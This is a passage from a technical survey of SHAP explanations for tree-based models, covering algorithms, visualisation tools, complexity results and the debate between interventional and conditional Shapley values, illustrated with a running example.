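Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, reduced the running time further by replacing the sum over coalition sizes with an integral evaluated at eight fixed points. They tested the method on 12 XGBoost models, computing the pair interactions for 100 rows. On a CPU, it was between 3.8 and 58 times faster than TreeSHAP on ten of the models, with a median of about 13. On the other two, TreeSHAP did not finish within ten minutes, while the new method took 13 and 3 seconds. On a GPU, it was faster than the existing program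 in 8 of 11 comparisons but took more than twice as long in two of them.

Tests on larger groups of features compared the new method with TreeSHAP-IQ, using Python versions of both on a single row. The new method was 19 to 26 times faster for triples. On one model of forest cover types, its speedup grew from 12 times for pairs to about 1,200 times for groups of six.

The gap widens because the new method's running time depends on the number of features on one path rather than in the whole dataset. The forest data have 54 features, but no path in that model tests more than 18 of them. For a given feature, there are about 2.9 million ways to choose five others from the remaining 53 to form a group of six, but only about 6,200 ways to choose them from 17.

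### What an interaction value leaves out

The same interaction value can arise from opposite situations. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) illustrates this with two functions of two independent features, each equally likely to be high or low. The first function outputs 1 if either feature is high. When both are high, either alone would be enough, and the joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. The second function outputs 1 only if both features are high. When the first feature is high and the second is low, the second cancels the effect of the first, and the joint effect is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

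The running example contains both cases. In the conditional game, the joint effect for the row (1,1) is −20 because A and B overlap. In the path-dependent game, the joint effect for the row (1,0) is −40 because A contributes 40 by itself and nothing once we know that B = 0.

Oh fitted random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks to data from artificial functions with known interactions, then compared how well several methods found those interactions. For a function with *n* interacting pairs, accuracy was the share of the *n* highest-scoring pairs that were correct. On the two kinds of tree model, k-SII reached about 94 per cent and TreeSHAP interaction values about 91 per cent. Oh's new method reached 89 to 91 per cent. TreeSHAP was 7 to 20 times faster than k-SII. Some errors occurred because the fitted models had learned small interactions that the original functions did not contain.

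Oh's method compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect in the full row, and also measures the effect of all the other features together. It then labels the feature, for example, as amplified, redundant or switched off by the others. These labels were right in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. Labels based only on the sign and size of Shapley scores were right about half the time, and they never distinguished redundant features from features switched off by another.

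The Shapley scores did contain the missing information, however. When Oh applied the same labelling rules to k-SII and included the total credit of the other features, accuracy rose to between 84 and 91 per cent, depending on the rule and the model. With TreeSHAP interaction values, accuracy was lower, at 77 to 81 per cent, mainly because the rules missed most cases in which the other features reversed a feature's effect.

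In random forests trained on four real datasets, 45 to 57 per cent of the comparisons between features with nearly identical SHAP values involved different labels. These percentages cover only the roughly one-quarter of results that had a reliable label and a large enough effect. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but it acted almost entirely by itself in one wine, while the other properties amplified its effect in the other.

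Correlated features can also lead a model to learn interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues examined a random forest that predicted house prices and found that most of the influential pairs were substitutes, meaning that when both features lowered the predicted price, their interaction raised it. They suspected that correlation was the cause. They had replaced hidden features with fixed averages, so a known feature could not carry information about a hidden one, unlike in the conditional game. If correlation was the cause, it must have acted during training, by shaping the function the forest learned.

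## 2019–2020: from many local explanations to a picture of the model

TreeSHAP is fast enough to explain every row of a dataset, producing a table of SHAP values with one row per case and one column per feature. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues proposed two plots of such a table and a way to cluster people by their rows. *Explainable AI for Trees* expanded these into five tools and tried them on three medical datasets.

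The mortality model predicts a relative death rate, on a log scale, for 14,407 people from 79 features such as age, blood pressure and blood protein. The kidney model uses 333 features from 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients. Each visit is a separate row, so one patient can appear several times in a plot. The hospital model predicts how long procedures last, using 2,185 features from 147,000 procedures. The team used the path-dependent game by default and the interventional game to explain the loss.

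For the running example, the whole table fits on a page:

| Row (A, B) | Number of rows | Output | Path-dependent: A | Path-dependent: B | Interventional: A | Interventional: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 40 | 100 | 45 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| (1,0) | 10 | 0 | 20 | −60 | 5 | −45 |
| (0,1) | 10 | 0 | −45 | 5 | −45 | 5 |
| (0,0) | 40 | 0 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

### Summary plots

The simplest way to summarize a column is by its mean absolute SHAP, the average size of the feature's SHAP values. This number mixes the size of an effect with how often it occurs. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the estimated log death rate of one person in a hundred, multiplying that person's estimated death rate by about 7, and contributes nothing for anyone else. Its mean absolute SHAP is 0.02, the same as that of a feature that shifts everyone's output by a negligible 0.02.

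A summary plot keeps the individual SHAP values. Each feature has a horizontal strip, and each person is a dot positioned by the feature's SHAP value for that person. Dots with similar SHAP values pile up, so the strip is thicker where an effect is more common. A dot's colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. If the red dots are on the right, high values of the feature raise the output.

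In the mortality model, age had the largest effects, with old people far to the right and young people far to the left. Sex came next. Being a man instead of a woman added about 0.6 to the log death rate, roughly as much as seven more years of age. Blood protein had a small average effect, but its strip had a long tail of red dots on the right, which means that a high protein level was among the most important features for a few people. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, an account of the work from the University of Washington's Allen School, gives this as its example of a rare risk factor with a large effect.

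Several other features had similar tails, all towards higher risk. Lundberg's team took this to mean that many kinds of abnormal measurement are linked to unusually early death, but few to unusually long life. However, the tails depend on what the survey measured, and each contains few people, so the model has little data to learn these effects from. The plot has no error bars to show how well the data support them.

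A tail does not identify a cause either. High blood protein might accompany an illness that the survey did not record. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that a feature with a high SHAP value may be a proxy for something nobody measured.

The order of the strips can also depend on the game. In the running example's path-dependent game, the mean absolute SHAP is 32.5 for A and 20.5 for B, so A's strip would come first. In the interventional game, it is 25 for both, so they tie. Whether a low average justifies dropping a feature from the model is a separate question.

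### Dependence plots

A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail. It plots the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, again with one dot for each row. The vertical spread of the dots at a given feature value shows how much the feature's contribution varies with the other features.

In the mortality model, the plot for systolic blood pressure reproduced a known turning point above which risk climbs. The dots had a wide vertical spread at high pressures, and when the team coloured them by age, the higher ones belonged mostly to younger people. The kidney model's plot also had a turning point, but its vertical spread was partly related to levels of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product.

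A partial dependence plot would hide this spread because it draws a single average curve. In the running example, the average output is 50 when A is set to 1 in every row and 0 when A is set to 0, so the curve rises by 50. It does not show that A has no effect on the output when B = 0. The dependence plot for the interventional game has dots at two heights above A = 1, at 30 for rows with B = 1 and at 5 for rows with B = 0.

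A dependence plot does not reliably show how a prediction would change if a feature's value changed. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a doctor who uses a model of heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for patients aged 53, so the doctor might conclude that the model would give the same patient a higher risk at 53. For one patient in their data, the SHAP values of age rose with age among the 50 most similar patients, but the prediction fell when they raised the patient's age and kept everything else fixed.

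This can happen because changing one feature also changes the SHAP values of the others. In the running example, changing A to 1 in the row (0,0) raises A's SHAP value from −20 to 5 in the interventional game, which looks like an increase of 25 in the output. But B's SHAP value falls from −20 to −45, and the output stays at 0.

Günther and colleagues explain that in the interventional game the plot follows the prediction exactly if the model is additive, that is, a sum of functions of one feature each. They also prove an approximate version for a group of similar rows. If, for every feature, the variance of its SHAP values among rows with the same value of that feature is at most $\varepsilon$ on average, then an additive model can reproduce the original one within the group with a mean squared error of at most $M^2\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of features. With 79 features, $M^2$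 is 6,241, so the bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is very small.

They therefore propose adding a band to the plot. For every row in the group, the software varies the feature, records how the prediction changes, and draws the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can read the plot as a rough description of the model's behaviour for similar patients only if the band is narrow. Even then, the plot describes only the model, and Günther and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat interventional SHAP values as evidence of statistical or causal relationships in the real world.

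Researchers also disagree about which plot better shows a feature's general effect on the predictions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* recommends partial dependence plots for this purpose and advises against SHAP. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared the two by adding up the feature effects read from each method's curves and measuring how well the total reproduced the model's output on unseen data. Across 13 real and 9 artificial datasets, partial dependence was slightly better when the features were independent, as the theory predicted, while SHAP did best on real data with dependent features. The test measures only how well a sum of separate curves can reproduce the output, so it doesn't account for the vertical spread in a SHAP dependence plot.

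### Interaction plots

Vertical spread shows that other features matter, but not how much each contributes. An interaction plot shows the effect of a chosen pair of features by plotting their SHAP interaction value on the vertical axis instead of the SHAP value. A companion plot can show the main effect alone.

In the running example's path-dependent game, when A = 1, A's SHAP value is 45 if B = 1 and 20 if B = 0. Both values include a main effect of 40. The rest is A's half of the interaction with B, which is +5 if B = 1 and −20 if B = 0 and so accounts for the whole difference of 25. The main-effect plot therefore has a single height at each value of A, and the interaction plot shows all the spread.

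With more than two features, some spread can remain in the main effects, because the matrix of pair interactions does not separate out interactions among three or more features. In the mortality model, removing the interaction with age still eliminated most of the spread in the blood pressure plot.

How A's effect is split between the two plots depends on the game. In the interventional game, A's main effect above A = 1 is 10, and its share of the interaction is +20 or −5. The total spread is again 25, but someone comparing the main-effect plots would think that A mattered four times as much by itself in the path-dependent game.

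Another difficulty is the number of possible plots. The mortality model has 3,081 pairs of features and the kidney model has 55,278, so an analyst has to choose a few, usually those with the largest interaction values. Some of the patterns found this way may be accidents of the training data. An analyst can't tell from a plot which patterns are stable, so they need checking on other data.

### Monitoring plots

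Deployed models often get worse because their input changes. A hospital may rename a room, alter a form or adopt a new technique. Tracking the average loss over time, the usual safeguard, may show that something is wrong but not which feature is responsible. A monitoring plot divides the loss among the features. For one feature, it shows the SHAP values of the loss for successive predictions. Negative values mean the feature reduced the error, and positive values mean it increased the error.

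To test the idea, Lundberg's team trained a model on the first year of the hospital data and simulated its use over the next three years. Two-thirds of the way through this period, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The error was not visible in the average loss, but the monitoring plot for room 6 changed sharply when the swap began.

Such an error can be hard to see in the average loss. If the two rooms handled 4 per cent of all procedures and the swap raised the loss for those procedures by 10 per cent, the average loss would rise by about 0.4 per cent, which ordinary week-to-week variation could easily hide. The plot for room 6 shows only the part of the loss that comes from the room label.

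The team also found two problems they had not planted. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the feature for general anaesthesia briefly increased the loss. They traced this to a previously unnoticed, temporary configuration fault in the electronic records that had affected some of the procedures.

The other problem developed slowly. At first, knowing that a patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, helped the model predict the duration. Over time it helped less, and eventually it made the predictions worse. The records were correct in this case. New technology and staffing changes had altered how long it took to treat the condition by ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue, so the relationship the model had learned was out of date.

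In both cases the plot pointed to a feature, and people had to find the reason. With 2,185 features to watch, a hospital would also need a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. The experiment showed three successful detections but did not measure how often the plots would raise false alarms. The values also come from the rescaling approximation for the loss, so some of the credit or blame assigned to one feature may belong to another.

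Monitoring the loss requires the true outcomes. A hospital learns how long a procedure took on the same day, but it may have to wait four years to check a prediction about kidney failure. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests measuring the model's uncertainty on shifted data instead, training a second model to predict that uncertainty, and explaining the second model with Shapley values. This can identify features that make the first model less certain, but it helps explain errors only if uncertainty and errors rise together.

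Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that monitoring the SHAP values of the predictions themselves is less reliable. They added noise to the test data of random forests and XGBoost models and checked whether the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP changed. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, one type of noise left the order of the top ten features unchanged in both models. Another type reordered the random forest's top ten but didn't change which features were in it.

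Meanwhile, the random forest's false positive rate, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom it flagged anyway, rose in both groups. In the legally protected group, it rose from 38 per cent to 45 per cent after mild changes to the data and 70 per cent after strong ones. In the other group, it rose from 10 per cent to 13 and 36 per cent respectively. Age, one of the altered features, was not among the top five features before or after the change.

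Zafar and colleagues attribute this stability to TreeSHAP fitting a simple model to altered copies of each row, but TreeSHAP doesn't work that way. A simpler explanation is that SHAP values of a prediction are calculated without the true outcome. A model can use the same features to the same extent and be wrong more often. The study did not test SHAP values of the loss, so its result is not evidence against the monitoring plots of 2019.

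Zafar and colleagues' framework, which combines SHAP rankings with other warning signs, flagged all 22 comparisons for an audit, including several in which the model's performance barely changed. They did not test it on data without drift, so they could not say how many of its alarms would be false.

### Clustering by explanation

The remaining tool groups similar cases by clustering their SHAP values instead of their raw feature values. Ordinary clustering on raw features has no natural way to weigh a difference of 10 kilograms against one of 10 years, and it also counts features unrelated to the outcome. SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output, and they are close to zero for features the model hardly uses. Lundberg and colleagues called this supervised clustering because the outcome the model learned to predict determines which differences matter.

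In the running example, three kinds of row have an output of 0, but their explanations differ. In the interventional game, B lowers the output for (1,0), A lowers it for (0,1), and both lower it equally for (0,0). Adding a hundred features that the tree never tests would not change these differences, because those features would all have SHAP values of 0. In the raw data, however, their variation could outweigh that of A and B.

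For the mortality data, the team used hierarchical clustering, which starts with individuals and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The resulting groups contained people who had similar predicted risk for similar reasons. According to the Allen School account, they included younger people with signs of inflammation and older people who were underweight.

For the kidney data, the team used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the explanations varied most, then plotted each visit along the two main ones. Blood creatinine and the ratio of protein to creatinine in the urine stood out. Each identified high-risk patients whom the other missed, which supports the clinical practice of measuring both. A similar plot of the raw features did not show this pattern.

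Clustering by explanation has since become common in medical research. *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* (2026) credits Cooper and colleagues with introducing the method, which they used to group COVID-19 patients by the SHAP values of their symptoms. However, Lundberg and Lee had already grouped participants in an Alzheimer's study the same way in 2017.

In *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026) trained a weighted ensemble of models to predict falls in hospital. They used the records of 932,102 patients at a German university hospital, about 1 per cent of whom had fallen. They sorted 3,016 patients whose falls the model had detected into nine profiles according to their SHAP values. They then assigned each of 9,139 new patients with a predicted risk of at least 8 per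 cent to the nearest profile.

Two of the profiles had similar risks but different explanations, which a risk score alone would not show. Just under 14 per cent of the patients in each later fell, and the average predicted risk was about 15 per cent in both. The predictions rested mainly on rehabilitation and physical therapy in one profile, and more on complex treatments, including radiotherapy and chemotherapy, in the other. A nurse might check mobility first for a patient in the rehabilitation profile, and fatigue or nerve damage for one in the treatment profile. The team did not test whether using the profiles prevents falls, and it warned against interpreting the SHAP values as causes to be treated.

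Across all nine profiles, the share of patients who fell ranged from 12.5 to 45 per cent, a ratio of 3.6. Five methods of clustering the raw features reached ratios of 1.5 to 1.9. However, the two profiles with the highest fall rates contained only 140 and 113 patients. Among the other seven, the highest rate was 18.8 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. The comparison also favours SHAP values because they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the profiles partly sort patients by predicted risk. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues did not compare the profiles with groups based on predicted risk alone.

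A clustering algorithm will divide data even if there are no distinct groups. The fall profiles had a silhouette score of 0.155, where 0 means that clusters overlap and 1 means that they are clearly separate. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave broadly similar profiles, but the team regarded nine as a convenient number of profiles, not the only correct one.

Clusters may also do little more than divide the samples by one dominant feature, a particular risk in a mortality model where age outweighs everything else. *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes* (2026), on brain changes in women with migraine, checks for this by repeating the clustering within a narrow band of middle-aged participants and comparing the result with the original groups. If the groups reflected only age, they should not reappear.

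The choice of game can also change the clusters. In the running example's interventional game, the explanation of (0,0) is the same distance, about 35, from those of (1,0) and (0,1). In the path-dependent game, its distance to (1,0) is 57, while its distance to (0,1) is still 35. An algorithm that merges the nearest groups first would therefore group (0,0) with (0,1), only because the tree splits on A before B.

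## 2020–2025: the dispute over which Shapley values are computed

Lundberg's team first presented the path-dependent procedure as an estimate of the conditional expectation and later of the interventional expectation, but in general it gives neither. Critics asked whether a fast algorithm for conditional values could exist, and whether conditional values were the right ones to use.

### A six-row counterexample

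*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) gives a small counterexample that demonstrates a problem users had already raised in online discussions. The dataset has two binary features and six rows, with (0,0) and (1,1) occurring twice each and (0,1) and (1,0) once each. The tree splits on the first feature at the root and on the second below it.

Suppose we know only that the second feature is 0. Three rows match, and two of them are (0,0), so the correct conditional average weights the output for (0,0) by 2/3 and the output for (1,0) by 1/3. The path-dependent procedure weights each by 1/2, because the root sends three of the six rows each way. If these outputs were 90 and 0, the conditional average would be 60, but the procedure would return 45.

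The same error makes the procedure return 50 instead of 80 in the running example when only B = 1 is known. In a tree like this one, which tests each of two binary features once, the path-dependent game takes the conditional value whenever the root feature is known and the interventional value when only the lower feature is known.

### Why no repair can be both exact and fast

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that no correction to the weights can give the exact values in polynomial time for every dataset unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. This is because computing conditional SHAP values from the rows of a dataset is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

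A single $v(S)$ is easy to compute in one pass through the data, by averaging the outputs of the rows that match the known values. The difficulty is combining $2^M$ of these averages. In the path-dependent game, TreeSHAP can group coalitions by size because each leaf's weight is a product with one factor per feature. The number of rows that match a coalition does not factor this way, so the same grouping does not work.

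The proof connects these row counts to a problem in logic. Suppose all features are binary and the row to explain is all 1s. Each row of the data and each feature gets its own true-or-false variable. For each 0 in the data, the variable for its row or the variable for its feature must be true.

A feature counts as known when its variable is false. The variable for any row with a 0 in a known feature must then be true, while the variable for a row that matches the explained row on every known feature can be true or false. A coalition with $r$ matching rows therefore accounts for $2^r$ solutions. If the data are (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), the four coalitions have 4, 2, 2 and 1 matching rows, which gives 16 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 26 solutions.

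Provan and Ball showed in 1983 that counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm for conditional SHAP values could be used to count these solutions.

The result holds even for a model that just returns the value of one feature, which a tree with a single split can do. Taking the distribution from a tree instead of from the data does not help either, because any binary dataset can be written as a tree at most about twice its size.

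For trees, SHAP values are hard to compute only when the features are dependent. If the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, which takes polynomial time for trees and sums of trees. But even a simple form of dependence can make the problem hard. In a naive Bayes distribution, all the other features depend on one common feature and are otherwise independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that deciding whether a SHAP value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard under such distributions, again for a model that returns a single feature.

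These results concern the worst case as the number of features grows. With ten features, 1,024 passes through the data give the exact values of the conditional game.

### Sums are easy and votes are hard

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended the analysis to other games and models. This table gives their results for explaining one prediction of a tree-based model, depending on the distribution that supplies the hidden features:

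| Model | Game | Independent features | Rows of a dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, or ensemble that sums or averages | Interventional | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Single tree, or ensemble that sums or averages | Conditional | Polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Ensemble that classifies by vote | Interventional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Ensemble that classifies by vote | Conditional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |

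A hidden Markov model generates the features one after another from a sequence of unobserved states. It can represent both independent features and the rows of a dataset, so the polynomial-time result in the last column covers more distributions than interventional TreeSHAP, which works from a list of background rows. For conditional values computed from a dataset, the earlier #P-hardness proof is stronger than the NP-hardness result in the table.

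Shapley values are hard to compute for voting ensembles because the outcome of a vote is not a sum of the trees' outputs, so linearity no longer applies. The log-odds of an XGBoost classifier are such a sum and belong in the first row of the table, but its final yes-or-no answer belongs in the third.

Marzouk and colleagues proved that voting ensembles are hard to explain even against a single background row. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. For a list of $m$ clauses, they build $m$ trees, each voting yes if its clause is true and one extra feature equals 1. They then add $m-1$ trees that always vote no. A majority of the $2m-1$ trees votes yes only if the extra feature is 1 and every clause is true.

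When a row of 1s is explained against a background row of 0s, the hybrids of the two rows cover every possible assignment. The extra feature changes the vote exactly when the assignment satisfies all the clauses, so its SHAP value is positive if a solution exists and zero otherwise. A fast way to compute that value would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proved that computing SHAP values for voting ensembles of trees remains #P-hard even when every tree has a constant size and the features are independent. Having only a few trees does help, because an algorithm can then go through every combination of leaves. Three trees with 64 leaves each have at most 262,144 combinations, while 100 such trees could have as many as $64^{100}$. By contrast, Bassan and colleagues found that computing SHAP values for voting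 ensembles of linear models is already hard with two models.

### Two trees with the same function

The path-dependent game avoids these drawbacks, but its values depend on how the tree is built. In the running example, splitting on B first swaps the two features' values, 45 and 15, for the row (1,1), even though the function stays the same.

For the row (1,0), the result depends arbitrarily on which feature the tree splits on first. If it splits on A first, A gets 20 and B gets −60, exactly the values of the conditional game. If it splits on B first, A gets 5 and B gets −45, exactly the values of the interventional game. A user who knew only the model's predictions could not tell which of the two to expect.

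The training algorithm chooses the better tree, but the other layout still matters when the choice is almost a tie. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a near-tie with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which range from −1 to 1. The output is 2.03 if $X_2$ is negative. If $X_2$ is positive, the output is 1 when $X_1$ is negative and 2 when $X_1$ is positive.

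| | $X_1$ negative | $X_1$ positive |
|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ positive | Output 1, 27% of rows | Output 2, 39% of rows |
| $X_2$ negative | Output 2.03, 33% of rows | Output 2.03, 1% of rows |

A first split on $X_2$ leaves an average variance of about 0.160, and a first split on $X_1$ leaves about 0.158. A slightly different training sample could reverse the order. The average output is 1.74, so a row in the top left cell has −0.74 to divide between the features:

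| Game and tree | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $X_2$ at the root | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, $X_1$ at the root | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

For at least 27 per cent of the data, the feature that lowers the output most is $X_1$ for one tree and $X_2$ for the other. Filom and colleagues worked at a financial services company, where such a reversal matters legally. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and here the main reason would depend on a detail of the tree that does not affect any prediction.

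*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* proves that when features are correlated, path-dependent values can fail to converge to the interventional values even as the number of rows grows without limit. With 100 million rows in the same proportions, the tree in the running example would have the same shares of cover at every split, and A would still receive 45 instead of 30. The paper proves only that such cases exist, not that every correlated dataset produces a large gap. When the features are independent, the two games agree given enough data.

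Evidence is mixed on how large the gap is in practice. Simulations in the same paper showed substantial differences. However, *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) found path-dependent and interventional values nearly identical on synthetic and medical data, at least compared with how far either differed from the paper's new method.

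### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Neither the conditional nor the interventional game changes with the layout of a tree, but they disagree about what a feature deserves credit for. Take again the model that returns 100 times A, with the running example's data. For the row (1,1):

| Game | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{A\})$ | $v(\{B\})$ | $v(\{A,B\})$ | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
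| Conditional | 50 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 35 | 15 |
| Interventional | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The conditional game gives B 15 because B = 1 makes A = 1 more likely. This violates an axiom that Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi proposed in 2019, under which a feature must receive zero if changing it never changes the model's output. It doesn't violate Shapley's dummy axiom, which is less strict, because B changes $v(S)$.

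Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defended the interventional game on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, and to measure the effect of a cause we have to set it to a value and see what follows. Observing that B = 1 tells us something about A, but setting the model's input B to 1 leaves its input A unchanged. In this model the output then stays the same, so B has no effect.

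The argument for the conditional game starts from the fact that features in real data are related. In 2019 Kjersti Aas and colleagues proposed several ways to estimate conditional values for dependent features, and Christopher Frye and colleagues later argued that ignoring the dependence causes problems. For example, the interventional game can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. If B were a protected characteristic and A a close proxy for it, a lender could remove B from the model, and B's interventional value would be zero. But its conditional value of 15 would show that applicants with B = 1 still tend to get a higher score.

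Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but received a nonzero conditional value because it is correlated with the features the model used.

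The same experiment shows a weakness of the conditional game: the explanation depends on which unused features someone chooses to list. Adding body mass index reduced the credit of the other features, although the model hadn't changed. In the model that returns 100 times A, A receives 50 if it is the only feature listed and 35 if B is listed too. Conditional values also can't distinguish a disguised use of a protected characteristic from a harmless correlation. Chen and colleagues noted that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

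### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argued that the right game depends on the purpose of the explanation. They described interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". The summary by Campbell and colleagues swaps these labels.

In a linear model, the interventional value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_i$ is its average. This value doesn't depend on the other features, but the conditional value can change when features are correlated. Chen and colleagues used the function $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, with normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1, and explained the row (1,1,1). The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$, their conditional values are $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$. At a correlation of 0.8 these are 2.4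 and 2.6, and both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

As an example of when an explanation should describe the model itself, Chen and colleagues imagined loan applicants who want to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster under the interventional ranking.

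This result follows almost directly from the formula. In a logistic regression the log-odds are linear, so a feature's interventional value is exactly the amount by which the log-odds change when that feature is set to its average. The conditional ranking could only do worse on this test. The experiment also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others, which may not be true of features such as income and debt.

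A biological example from Chen and colleagues favoured conditional values instead. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. When they ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, the conditional ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional one, and both did better than chance. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would rather have a correlated group on the list than only the gene the Lasso happened to keep.

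However, the biologist could also change the model. When Chen and colleagues used an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated genes, the interventional values also spread credit across those genes. Part of the conditional game's advantage therefore came from giving credit to useful genes that the Lasso tends to drop.

Chen and colleagues concluded that interventional values suit most applications of explainable AI, because the usual goal is to explain a model. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* favors them even when the goal is to learn about the real relationship between the features and the outcome. It adds that the features must then be independent or the analyst must make further assumptions, because the data contain no information about feature combinations that don't occur.

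### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to the interventional game is that it relies on the model's outputs for combinations of feature values unlike those in the training data. Training does not ensure that these outputs are sensible.

An extreme version of the running example shows what is at stake. Suppose that half of the rows are (1,1) and half are (0,0), so A and B are always equal. A model that returns 100 times A, one that returns 100 times B, and one that returns 100 only if both are 1 would make the same predictions for every row in the data. For the row (1,1), their values are:

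| Model | Interventional: A | Interventional: B | Conditional: A | Conditional: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times A | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 times B | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 if both are 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The differences in interventional values are noise to someone studying the data, because no row could show which model is right. They are useful to someone responsible for the model, because the three models will behave differently if a broken sensor or a change in the population separates A from B, and the conditional values don't show this risk.

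### Better estimates of the conditional values

Anyone who wants conditional values has to estimate them. Using only the rows that match exactly works badly for continuous features. If no two rows share a value in any column, any single feature value identifies its row, so when explaining a row in the dataset, $v(S)$ equals that row's prediction for every coalition except the empty one. The first feature added to the coalition gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same SHAP value, and even a fast exact computation would be useless.

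Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, proposed two estimators for trees that do not require an exact match. The Discrete estimator divides each continuous feature into ten bins and counts the rows that fall into the same bins as the explained row. The running example needs no binning, and the estimator gives the correct conditional values of 30 and 30. But with many features, few rows share all the same bins, so the estimates become unstable.

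The Leaf estimator uses the ranges that the tree defines. For each leaf that the known features allow, it takes the rows whose known features lie within the leaf's ranges and calculates the share of them that reach the leaf. These shares may not add up to 1, so the estimator divides them by their total.

Suppose we know only that B = 1. Of the 50 rows with B = 1, 40 reach the leaf with output 100, a share of 0.8. The leaf for A = 0 has no condition on B, so its share is 50 out of all 100 rows, or 0.5. The shares add up to 1.3, so the estimate is 100 × 0.8/1.3, or about 61.5. This is closer to the correct 80 than the path-dependent value of 50. The SHAP values become about 39 for A and 21 for B, compared with path-dependent values of 45 and 15 and correct values of 30 each. Amoukou and colleagues argue that the remaining error disappears as the data grow if the leaves also shrink towards single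 points, which cannot happen in a tree with three leaves.

They tested the Leaf estimator on a random forest trained on 10,000 simulated rows with five features, where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.7. The features followed a normal distribution, so they could calculate the correct conditional Shapley values. For each row, they divided the error in each feature's Shapley value by the size of the correct value and added up the five results. The average total was 0.90 for the Leaf estimator and 3.31 for path-dependent TreeSHAP, or about 18 and 66 per cent per feature. This measure exaggerates errors in features with small Shapley values. A simpler test checked whether the methods picked out the features with the three highest and lowest Shapley values. The Leaf estimator scored 94 per cent and TreeSHAP 86 per cent. TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent but fell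 behind the Leaf estimator as the correlation grew.

The Leaf estimator is slower than TreeSHAP. It took 64 seconds to explain 1,000 rows of a census dataset with 12 features, while TreeSHAP took 3.3 seconds. With 500 simulated features, the Leaf estimator took 65 seconds and TreeSHAP took 0.1. The Leaf estimator's running time grows exponentially with tree depth in the worst case, so it does not contradict the hardness results.

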